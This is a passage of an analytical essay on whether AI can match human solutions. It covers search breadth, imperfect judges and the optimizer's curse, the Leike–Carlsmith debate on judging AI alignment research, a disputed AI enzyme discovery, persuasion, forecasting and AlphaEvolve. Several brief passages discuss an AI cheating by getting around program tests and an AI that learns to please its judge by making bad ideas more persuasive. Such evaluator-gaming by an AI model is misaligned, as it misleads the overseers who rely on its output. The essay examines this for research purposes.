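An AI can satisfy the reach condition without finding the human solution if it finds another that is at least as good, perhaps by using different skills. For example, a chess program doesn't need a grandmaster's intuition if it can calculate far enough ahead. Anyone who lists human abilities that an AI lacks must therefore also show that no other ability would do the same job.

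This reply is most persuasive when a problem has many good solutions. Suppose each acceptable solution turns up once in every 10,000 attempts. If only one solution is acceptable, 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it. If 50 different solutions are acceptable, the chance is over 99%:

1 − (1 − 50/10,000)^1000 ≈ 0.993

Ana's planner doesn't have to think of the barbecue by the river if her friends would enjoy dozens of other dinners just as much. Likewise, a medical researcher may be content with any of several drugs that cure a disease equally well.

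A problem with only one right answer can still be solved in several ways. One of the competition problems that Yue and colleagues used asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits, so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three read down add up to 99. A language model found the answer, 45, by using algebra to work out that each column's digits must add up to 9 and the top row's to 8. A simple program with none of the model's mathematical skill could instead try all one million ways to fill the grid and count those that work.

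Trying every possible solution quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. A solution with 100 steps and ten options at each step has 10^100 possible versions, so even a very fast computer needs a way to tell which are promising. If people have a good way to do this and the AI does not, extra speed may not be enough. AlphaZero, for example, misjudged fortresses despite its enormous searches.

AlphaZero could win matches despite this weakness because a chess game offers many ways to win. But the question of whether White can win from a given fortress position has only one correct answer, and AlphaZero's other strengths may not help it find that answer. An AI can therefore replace a human skill in an activity overall without replacing it on every problem within that activity.

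The number of substitutes also depends on how good the best human solution is. If a driver's usual delivery route is 20% longer than necessary, many other routes are at least as short. If the driver has found the shortest possible route, the AI must find that route or another of the same length. An AI is therefore most likely to match humans with a different solution when theirs leaves a lot of room for improvement, and it may have to find almost the same solution when theirs is close to the best possible.

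Assuming that an AI can find a different solution that works as well as the human one is safer when using a human plan to estimate the least a dangerous AI could do than when predicting that human research will soon add nothing. Many other plans may work as well as the human one, but a whole field may include problems that have only one good solution and no practical way to find it except the way people do.

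## Whether the best solution is recognised once it is found

Even when an AI's search reaches the best solution humans could find, that solution is useful only if someone can pick it out from everything else the search produced. In 2022, Jan Leike asked what the best of 100, and then of a million, alignment ideas sampled from a future language model would look like. A million ideas would probably include some excellent ones. Leike was hopeful partly because he found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to come up with one.

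### Who has to recognise the solution

Sometimes only the AI needs to recognise the best solution. A chess engine, for example, plays the move it rates highest, whether or not spectators agree. But an AI may still choose badly from the solutions it has found, as the team of AlphaZero players did when its selection rule failed to pick a player that had solved the puzzle.

When people have to adopt the result, they usually make their own choice from the AI's shortlist. Suppose the shortlist includes the best idea 90% of the time and, when it does, people choose that idea 60% of the time. They end up with the best idea in 54% of cases. An AI that always shortlisted the best idea would raise that only to 60%, because people would still pass over it 40% of the time.

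People could accept whichever solution the AI rates highest instead of choosing for themselves. Chess players often do this with engines, and the engines' record of thousands of won games justifies it. A hospital considering an AI's top-rated treatment for a rare disease has no such record, at least until doctors have tried the AI's earlier recommendations on patients.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

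The number 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. You could find them by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and you would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If somebody tells you that the answer is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding the factors and the work of checking them widens as the numbers get longer. Nobody knows how to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on ordinary computers in a feasible time, yet a laptop can multiply two 300-digit numbers almost instantly.

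When a problem has a reliable check for correct answers, the judge can be far less able than the solver and doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer. Even a million wrong answers do no harm, since the check rejects them all. Mathematical proofs written so that a computer can verify them have the same advantages.

Comparing solutions can be easy even when nobody can prove that one is the best possible. If a driver has to visit 40 towns, anyone can add up the distances to see which of two routes is shorter, but proving that no shorter route exists may be very hard. The recognition condition requires only choosing the best of the candidates, so adding up the distances is enough.

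Other solutions, such as new drugs, are harder to compare because their quality becomes clear only after people use them. Confirming that an error exists is also easier than confirming that there are none. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI agents for research in economic theory, has one AI system attack the mathematical claims that another helps to produce. If the attacker points to a faulty step, a person can check it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns that if the attacker finds nothing, the claim has only survived the attempts made so far, and a mistake that both systems share would go unnoticed.

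### A million ideas and an imperfect judge

Suppose a model produces a million ideas, of which one in 1,000 is good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the bad ones. That accuracy would be impressive in most fields.

| | Ideas | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000 | 900 |
| Bad | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Of the 10,890 accepted ideas, only about 8% are good. Bad ideas are so common that even a 1% error rate lets through eleven times as many of them as good ones. In general, if g is the share of ideas that are good, a the share of good ideas that the judge accepts and b the share of bad ones, then

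share of accepted ideas that are good = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

Producing more ideas does not change this share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for the chance of getting a correct answer by picking at random from the accepted candidates. The formula gives the following results for this example.

| Ideas produced | Chance that at least one is good | Chance that the chosen one is good |
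|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 8.3% |

Beyond about 1,000 ideas, the AI's reach keeps improving but the users gain nothing. Real systems show a similar gap. Iyengar reports that a small Llama model, when allowed thousands of attempts, produced the right answer at least once for 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Its most common answer was right for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which released those attempts, found many problems on which the correct answer appeared too rarely to be the most common.

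The judge's task also gets harder as good ideas get rarer. If only one idea in 10,000 were good, less than 1% of the accepted ideas would be good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for models that learn from their own accepted answers. When such a model struggles with hard problems, a larger share of the answers it learns from are wrong. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI discovery, extends the problem to a growing archive of results. If the judge's error rate stays fixed, invalid results can enter the archive faster than new genuine ones, and a model that learns from the archive may repeat the errors.

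Extra attempts can make the outcome worse if accepting a bad solution is harmful. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied programs that pass their tests but contain hidden bugs. A model typically solves the easy tasks within a few attempts. Further attempts go to harder tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong, so at some point the expected harm from a bug outweighs the expected benefit of a correct program.

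### Checking again, and checking better

A second check can remove most of the bad ideas. If the judge re-examines the 10,890 accepted ideas, and its errors are independent of those in the first check, 810 good ideas and about 100 bad ones remain, so 89% are good. After a third such check, over 99% are good.

But a judge can repeat the same mistake at every check, just as an AI can when it reviews its own work. Suppose 999 of the 9,990 accepted bad ideas would fool the judge every time, and the judge is as accurate on the rest as before. A second check then leaves 810 good ideas and about 1,090 bad ones, so only 43% are good. A third check lowers that figure slightly, because it rejects a larger share of the good ideas than of the bad ones.

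Improving the judge's standards can do more than repeating the same check. If the judge accepted one bad idea in 10,000 instead of one in 100, 90% of the ideas it accepted would be good after a single check. Accepting every good idea, instead of 90% of them, would only raise the share of accepted ideas that are good from 8% to 9%. A judge should therefore be strict when good ideas are rare.

A strict judge can lower the success rate when there are few candidates, though. Iyengar tested a language model as a judge of software repairs written by an AI agent. The agent fixed 32.5% of the problems on its first attempt. When the judge could reject repairs, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

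Iyengar also measured how often judges share mistakes, using published verdicts from eight language models on another model's answers. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judged the answer correct. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict barely changed how often the system chose a right answer to the mathematics problems. On difficult science questions, it raised that rate by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidate answers. A majority vote improves on a single verdict only if it accepts fewer wrong answers relative to right ones, and on the mathematics problems the majority often agreed on the same mistake.

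More capable solvers can also make mistakes that are harder to catch. On a set of short programming problems, the basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both models are older, and GPT-4o wrote fewer wrong programs, but a checker that worked well for a weak AI may not work as well for a strong one. This problem can sometimes be fixed. Iyengar found that when AI judges scored answers instead of passing or failing them, wrong answers from the stronger of two models cleared a fixed pass mark more often. Adjusting the pass mark for each model removed the difference.

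### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Judges often rate ideas on a scale and choose the one with the highest rating. That rating is usually too high, even if the judge doesn't tend to overrate ideas in general. An idea can come out on top because it is good or because the judge happened to overrate it, so overrated ideas are more common among the winners than among all the ideas rated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

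Suppose a judge estimates the value of several options, all worth zero, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but with three options the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains, and with a million it averages almost 5.

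The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their earlier article gives figures for a choice among three options. When the gap between the options' true values is as large as a typical error, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73%. When the gap is three times that size, the average disappointment is only 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

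An idea that turns out worse than its rating can still be the right one to choose. Suppose the true values of an AI's ideas and the judge's errors in rating them both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of 30 ideas will look about 2.9 better than the average idea and really be about 1.4 better. The highest-rated of a million will look 6.9 better and be 3.4 better. The judge overrates its choice by more in the larger search but still ends up with a much better idea. That idea is still worse than the best of the million, which is almost 5 better than average.

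This result is more encouraging than the one for the judge who only accepts or rejects, because here the highest ratings go disproportionately to good ideas. Ratings aren't guaranteed to follow that pattern. If one idea in 100,000 is worthless but so well written that every judge gives it top marks, a search through a million ideas will find about ten of them, and one may well win. Iyengar proves that when someone picks the top-scoring answer, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores as the number of attempts grows, whether that share is high or low.

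The curse can also lead a judge to the wrong option when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine may be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest reads 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine uncertain boxes contain 45 coins.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the judge knew beforehand, and to trust unreliable estimates less. If the average idea is worth zero, true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of e, the adjusted value is

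adjusted value = estimate / (1 + e²)

Adjusting ratings for their likely error can change which idea looks best. An idea rated 5 with an error of 3 drops to 0.5, while an idea rated 2 with an error of 1 drops only to 1. However, the adjustment requires a reasonable estimate of how large the errors are. One commenter objects that the adjusted values still rest on earlier guesses about value and reliability, which may be mistaken too. A judge who has never seen how an idea turned out has little basis for those guesses.

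### Three kinds of domain

How well anyone can judge a solution depends heavily on the subject. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of domain by how people evaluate the work.

In "number-go-up" domains, people can usually recognise the better of two honest attempts because a precise measurement shows which scored higher. For example, developers can measure how well a language model predicts text. However, an AI may still cheat, such as by getting around the tests for a program instead of writing one that works.

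Carlsmith calls ordinary empirical research "normal science" and includes mathematics and logic in it. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a theory fits the data and what else it predicts. Answering these questions takes more judgement than reading off a score, but experiments and proofs have helped researchers agree on a great deal. Solutions are harder to judge where such tests are scarce. Carlsmith mentions neuroscientists, who have limited access to the living brain, and economists, who often can't run controlled experiments.

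In "conceptual research", people mainly have to think and argue, and no later result shows who was right. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He believes these fields have made progress, but their experts still disagree widely and persistently. If a million essays on the nature of justice included the best one any philosopher could write, philosophers would probably not agree on which it was.

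A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. Carlsmith's categories allow for that, because they are based on how people can test the work, not how abstract it is. Relativity changed physicists' ideas of space and time, but it also made predictions they could check.

The objection still points to a difficulty for anyone choosing from a long list of ideas. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments has to choose which of a million proposals to test largely by thinking about them, even in a field where experiments would eventually settle every question. So deciding which proposals deserve a test remains hard, although it may be fairly easy to recognise a good solution once it has been tested.

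### Would human solutions be any easier to judge?

Leike argued that poor judgement is no reason to prefer human researchers. If people cannot tell whether an AI's alignment proposal is good, even with help from other AI systems, they will also struggle to adopt the right proposal when a human makes it. His argument has two premises:

1. People benefit from a human solution only if they can recognise that it is good.
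2. If they can recognise a good human solution, they can recognise an equally good one from an AI.
3. Therefore difficulty in recognising good solutions is no reason to leave the search to humans.

Carlsmith's reply addresses the second premise. People judge research partly by examining it and partly by what they know about how someone produced it. They often have good evidence that they or a colleague were honestly trying to get the right answer, not merely to win approval. They may lack that evidence for an AI, so they need to examine the same proposal more closely when it comes from one.

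In the example of the million ideas, suppose that the judge accepts 1% of the bad ideas when honest humans produce them. An AI that has learned to please the judge might make its bad ideas more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 10% of them. The share of accepted ideas that are good would then fall from 8% to less than 1%, even if the AI produced as many good ideas as the humans did.

Human researchers also want approval, and they can deceive themselves about their own work. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent a decade unable to decide whether he or Paul Christiano was right about alignment, although Yudkowsky considered both of them honest. Their unresolved disagreement makes judging AI proposals look harder, but it also supports Leike's point that people may fail to recognise a correct human proposal.

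Carlsmith suggests that people also study how an AI behaves on tasks where they can check the answers, and examine its internal workings, to learn how far to trust it where they can't. They can also have AI systems divide a hard judgement into smaller ones or argue opposing sides. He doubts that this would always be enough. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, however well the AIs debated it, and experts might be in the same position with research far beyond their own. Judging AI work that is only as good as that of top human experts should be considerably easier.

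Leike's argument is strong where people can check the solution itself. For example, anyone can check a proposed factorisation such as 83 × 97 by multiplying, without knowing who suggested it. Carlsmith's reply matters more in conceptual research, where the work itself provides weaker evidence that it is correct. His reply does not imply a permanent advantage for humans, because people could gather evidence about an AI's reliability over time.

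### Experts misjudging AI ideas

An experiment with research ideas suggests that experts can misjudge AI work in ways they don't misjudge human work. In an earlier study, experts in language processing rated ideas from an AI agent as more novel than ideas from human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the AI ideas also led to better research. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each project and writing a short paper. Reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

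| Average rating out of 10 | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the work | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall, before the work | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Overall, after the work | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The human ideas turned out about as effective as reviewers had expected, while ratings of the AI ideas fell by almost two points. In most comparisons, the ratings before and after the experiments were only weakly related, so a reviewer who chose the most promising proposals would often have chosen poorly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that the researchers changed only details of the experiments, about three per project, and not the proposed methods. They are therefore unlikely to have spoiled good ideas.

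The experiment does not show that the human ideas were better. Their lead after the ideas were carried out was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The AI agent also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models may write proposals that hold up better. The finding that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores is better established. It supports Carlsmith's reply, because the experts had overrated the AI ideas without knowing which ones came from an AI. They were also judging proposals of a kind they could have written themselves. If experts can't reliably pick the best of those, they will probably find it even harder to pick the best of a million ideas they could not have produced, unless they can test them.

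## What knowledge, experiments and time a solution needs

Reviewers changed their minds about many research ideas once somebody had carried them out, because the experiments gave them information that the proposals lacked. Finding a solution depends on information in the same way. Ana's planner was better than her brother at planning dinners, but it lacked his knowledge of the nut allergy.

### Knowledge that other people hold

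The economist Friedrich Hayek applied this point to whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that no central planner has all the relevant information, because much of it consists of local and temporary facts spread among millions of people. If a planner did have it, only a problem of calculation would remain. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. A planner far better at logistics than the shipper still couldn't fill those ships without knowing they had space.

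Prices pass on some of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to learn why. An AI can read prices too, and far more records than any planner had in 1945, so many of the facts Hayek had in mind are now easier to collect. Others stay private because the people who know them profit from keeping them secret. If the shipper told everyone about the half-empty ships, he would soon lose his business.

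Some knowledge is hard to share even when people want to share it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same difficulty in the early 1970s, when he studied British physicists trying to build a new type of laser. None of them had succeeded using published descriptions alone, and those who did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

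Face recognition, Polanyi's example of a tacit skill, is now something computers do very well. Nobody programmed them with an explanation of how people do it, but they can learn from millions of photographs. AI can therefore acquire a tacit skill if it has enough examples, or if it can practise and see the results. But there are few such examples of how to get an unreliable laser to work.

### An enzyme system that two groups found

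A recent dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to tell which knowledge a solution drew on. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model, Claude, had made a discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

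About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look, which Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. Beside one of the genes, an agent noticed a stretch of DNA that repeated at regular intervals.

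Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the work in a technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The system occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Yoon and colleagues argue that standard software would miss such a pattern because it sorts sequences by features that people specified in advance. Human experts can notice other oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences.

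Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology that described an enzyme of this kind in one jumbo phage, with a non-coding region next to it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system.

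Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. He told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years and had recognised the repeats more than a year earlier (reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). They had not published the work, but they had used Claude to help with it, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

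There is good evidence that Mestre's group made the discovery first. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that document his research, and a bioengineer at another institution said he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. Mestre is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes. Anthropic's statement was about published work, so none of this contradicts it.

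Whether his work helped Claude is much less certain. Mestre found it suspicious that Claude turned to the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed, in which other researchers recorded the RNA produced during a jumbo phage infection. However, anyone who suspected that the repeats produced RNA would have had good reason to look there, and Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He considers it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but did not publish their exact prompts, as The Irish Times notes. A biologist quoted by Scripps News says that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

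If Anthropic's account is right, the case is good evidence that an AI can sometimes match an unpublished human finding without the knowledge that led people to it. Claude would still have relied on DNA databases and an infection experiment that human scientists had produced. If Mestre's drafts reached the model, or if the scientists steered the search, Claude needed more human help than Anthropic claimed. In either case, for at least a year before the announcement, anyone who wanted to know about these repeats would have done better to ask Mestre than an AI that knew only the published literature, even if the AI was more intelligent than he was.

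### Experiments that take time

Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or uses those molecules. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory work. In the Scripps News article, Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, says most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

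Faster thinking shortens only part of such a project. If an AI thinks s times as fast as people, then

project time = human thinking time / s + waiting time

Suppose a project takes people four years of thinking and six years of waiting for patients, plants or cell cultures. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would cut the thinking to about a day and a half, but the project would still take six years.

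This delay does not by itself make an AI worse than humans, because humans would have to wait too. The AI falls behind if people started first. If a research group is five years into a six-year trial and keeps its data private, no other solver can have the result next year, however capable it is. An AI might also shorten the wait by choosing a more informative experiment, running many at once, or predicting results well enough to skip some experiments. AlphaFold's predictions let biologists skip some laboratory measurements of protein structures, although it learned from measurements that scientists had collected over decades.

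### Solutions that depend on who carries them out

Two families who have fought over a well for thirty years both trust an old schoolteacher who taught their children. She proposes that the families alternate days at the well, and they accept. An AI could have proposed the same schedule in seconds, but the families would have rejected it because neither would have trusted the other to keep to it.

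A promise works in a similar way. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the "right" to be sued is valuable to a company, since it gives it the power to make a promise. Its partners can rely on its word because it would lose something by breaking it. An AI that owns nothing and nobody can take to court lacks this power, even if it intends to keep its word.

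An AI could still find these solutions by recommending that the schoolteacher mediate, or that a company sign the contract. It would match the humans at working out what to do, but somebody else would have to do it. That matters most to forecasters trying to predict when human work will stop being useful, because the teacher would still have a job. The humans' advantage may not last, since a company could guarantee an AI's promises with its own money, and the families might come to trust the AI after a few years of fair decisions.

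### Perfect play and hidden answers

In other cases the problem itself limits what any solver can do. At tic-tac-toe, for example, an AI can only match a careful person. Arbital calls a problem "rich" if more computing power keeps leading to better solutions, and tic-tac-toe is not rich. Arbital adds that beating a particular person at tic-tac-toe in the real world is a different problem, because a player might bribe or distract the opponent. The limit therefore applies only to options that the rules allow.

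A problem can also lack richness because almost every solution is equally bad and nothing points towards the good one. Arbital compares this kind of problem to an inaccessible peak in the middle of a perfectly flat valley, and says that even a very advanced AI might do no better than a human at solving it.

Guessing a lock's six-digit code is an example. There are a million possible codes, and a wrong guess reveals nothing about the others. If a solver tries n different codes, the chance of opening the lock is

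n / 1,000,000

Intelligence doesn't appear in this formula. An AI that may try 900,000 codes has a 90% chance, and a person who tries 1,000 at random has a 0.1% chance. But the person also has a chance of succeeding where the AI fails:

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

Across 10,000 such locks, the person should open about one that the AI did not. The AI can rule this out only by trying every code. A lock's owner opens it on the first attempt because they know the code.

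Luck plays a part in real research too. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 after a mould happened to contaminate one of his dishes, but he also noticed that bacteria were dying around the mould. Most scientific problems offer more clues than a combination lock does, and a better solver has a larger advantage when there are more clues to use.

### Whether hard computation protects humans

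Some writers argue that most important problems are so hard that even a very capable AI would gain little over people. The pseudonymous writer Gwern sets out this argument and rejects it in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. It draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For example, a salesman wants the shortest route through a list of cities. In the worst case, every known method of finding the exact answer becomes hopelessly slow as the list grows. Simplified, the argument is:

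1. Most of the tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are this hard.
2. Even the best solver can therefore handle only slightly larger problems than the others can.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
4. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
5. Therefore even the most capable AI will have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern considers all of the premises doubtful or false. The theorems behind premise 1 usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, but people are usually content with a good solution to an ordinary case. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that navigates poorly follows markings painted on the floor.

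Premise 2 doesn't account for differences in speed and resources. Difficulty may grow just as steeply for two solvers as problems get larger, but the one with better code, special hardware or a million processors can solve much larger problems before reaching its limit.

Premises 3 and 4 fail when agents compete or when advantages build up. A horse that is a fraction of a second faster wins the whole prize. Gwern compares the ratings of Magnus Carlsen at his peak and Komodo, a leading chess engine in 2016, which imply that Komodo would score about 94% per game. If we ignore draws, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, so Carlsen's chance of winning would fall from about one in 17 for a single game to one in 500 for a match.

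Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. This convincingly answers anyone who expects hard problems to keep AI weak. But it concerns how much better an AI could be overall, and a solver that wins 99.8% of matches still loses some.

The salesman's route does suggest a more modest defence of the claim. If an AI's route is within 0.0474% of the shortest one, no human can improve on it by more than that, which is less than half a kilometre on a 1,000-kilometre route. When we can calculate how far a solution is from perfect, we therefore know the most a human could improve on it, even if we don't know how people would search.

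### Are people already near the limit at persuasion?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two important tasks, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Where chance plays a large part in a task, no amount of skill can prevent every error, and they think trained people are already near this limit at both. They accept that AI has far surpassed people at chess, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that.

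*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, has since reported strong evidence about persuasion. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Since the AI systems outperformed even these experts, human skill at persuasion in general can't have been close to a ceiling.

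Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower, because it concerns people acting against their own interests. They had objected to an earlier test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to the donations in the new study. People who donate after a conversation may be glad they did, so the study doesn't show that they could be persuaded to act against their interests, for example by giving a stranger the keys to a laboratory. The prediction may still be right, but their reason for it is now weaker. Trained persuaders left a lot of room for improvement in one kind of persuasion, so we need separate evidence that they leave none in another.

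These results are also averages, so the canvassers' results don't rule out that some donors would have given only to a person at the door, or only to a friend.

### Are people already near the limit at forecasting?

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event has probability p, given all the information available, and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

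p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the error nobody can avoid, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and one who says 60% expects 0.22. If most political events are like this, even a perfect AI would score only a little better than a good human, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI and people on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions. The strongest human entry combines the forecasts of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In October 2025, this group scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). The leading models had already passed the general public. If the trend continued, the institute expected them to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with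 a range of December 2025 to January 2028. In a separate contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus in the summer of 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

These figures are a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so we can't use them to judge who would win today. They fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, because they show models approaching the best human groups without clearly passing them. To show that both sides have reached a ceiling, the models would have to match those groups and then stop improving.

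A small lead in accuracy can also earn a lot of money. Suppose a bettor knows that some events have a 70% chance, while everyone else offers odds that imply 60%. Her expected Brier score is only 0.01 better than theirs. If she stakes a quarter of her money on each of 100 such events and wins 70 of the bets, she ends with almost nine times her starting money. This supports Gwern's point about advantages that build up, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling.

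The limit on a forecast's accuracy depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read every poll may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning, while her doctor, who knows she is about to withdraw, can be nearly certain she will lose. The doctor may be a poor forecaster on every other question, but will beat the best AI on this one unless someone tells the AI about the withdrawal.

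## Results from mathematics

Mathematicians rarely have private information like that which could let the candidate's doctor beat the best forecaster. The statement of a problem and the published literature usually contain everything needed to solve it, and nobody has to wait for patients to recover or plants to grow. Answers are also often easy to check, especially proofs in a language such as Lean, which a computer can verify. So when an AI fails to match mathematicians, the most likely reason is that its search never included a solution as good as theirs.

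The claim is especially likely to hold in mathematics, as it is in games. If an AI misses mathematical solutions that people find, it probably also misses some in medicine or politics, but success in mathematics would be weaker evidence about those subjects.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

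1. A person supplies a program that scores answers, and a first program, often a crude one, that produces an answer.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the programs it has stored and shows them to a language model along with their scores.
3. The language model proposes changes to one of the programs.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes, runs the new program and scores the result. It can start with easy tests, so that it wastes little time on bad ideas.
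5. It stores promising programs and goes back to step 2.

One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to place 11 points in a triangle of area 1. Any three of the points form a smaller triangle, and the aim is to make the smallest of these 165 triangles as large as possible. The scoring program only has to calculate the 165 areas and find the smallest. According to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.036 to 0.0365.

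AlphaEvolve can write a program that searches for good arrangements of the points, rather than one that places them directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, usually chose this approach. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far. A single slow request to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of arrangements.

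The scoring program separates good arrangements of points from bad ones by giving the bad ones low scores. AlphaEvolve can therefore only work on problems for which someone can write such a program.

### How often it matched the best known result

Mathematicians look for ways to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer individual multiplications. For two four-by-four matrices, the standard method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues report improvements for 14 matrix sizes. The full list reportedly covers 54 sizes and includes 38 ties, so AlphaEvolve fell short of the record on the other two.

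*AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its AI system of the same name on more than 50 open problems, mainly in analysis, geometry and combinatorics. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping. People still had the better answer on the remaining 5% or so, which amounts to a few problems.

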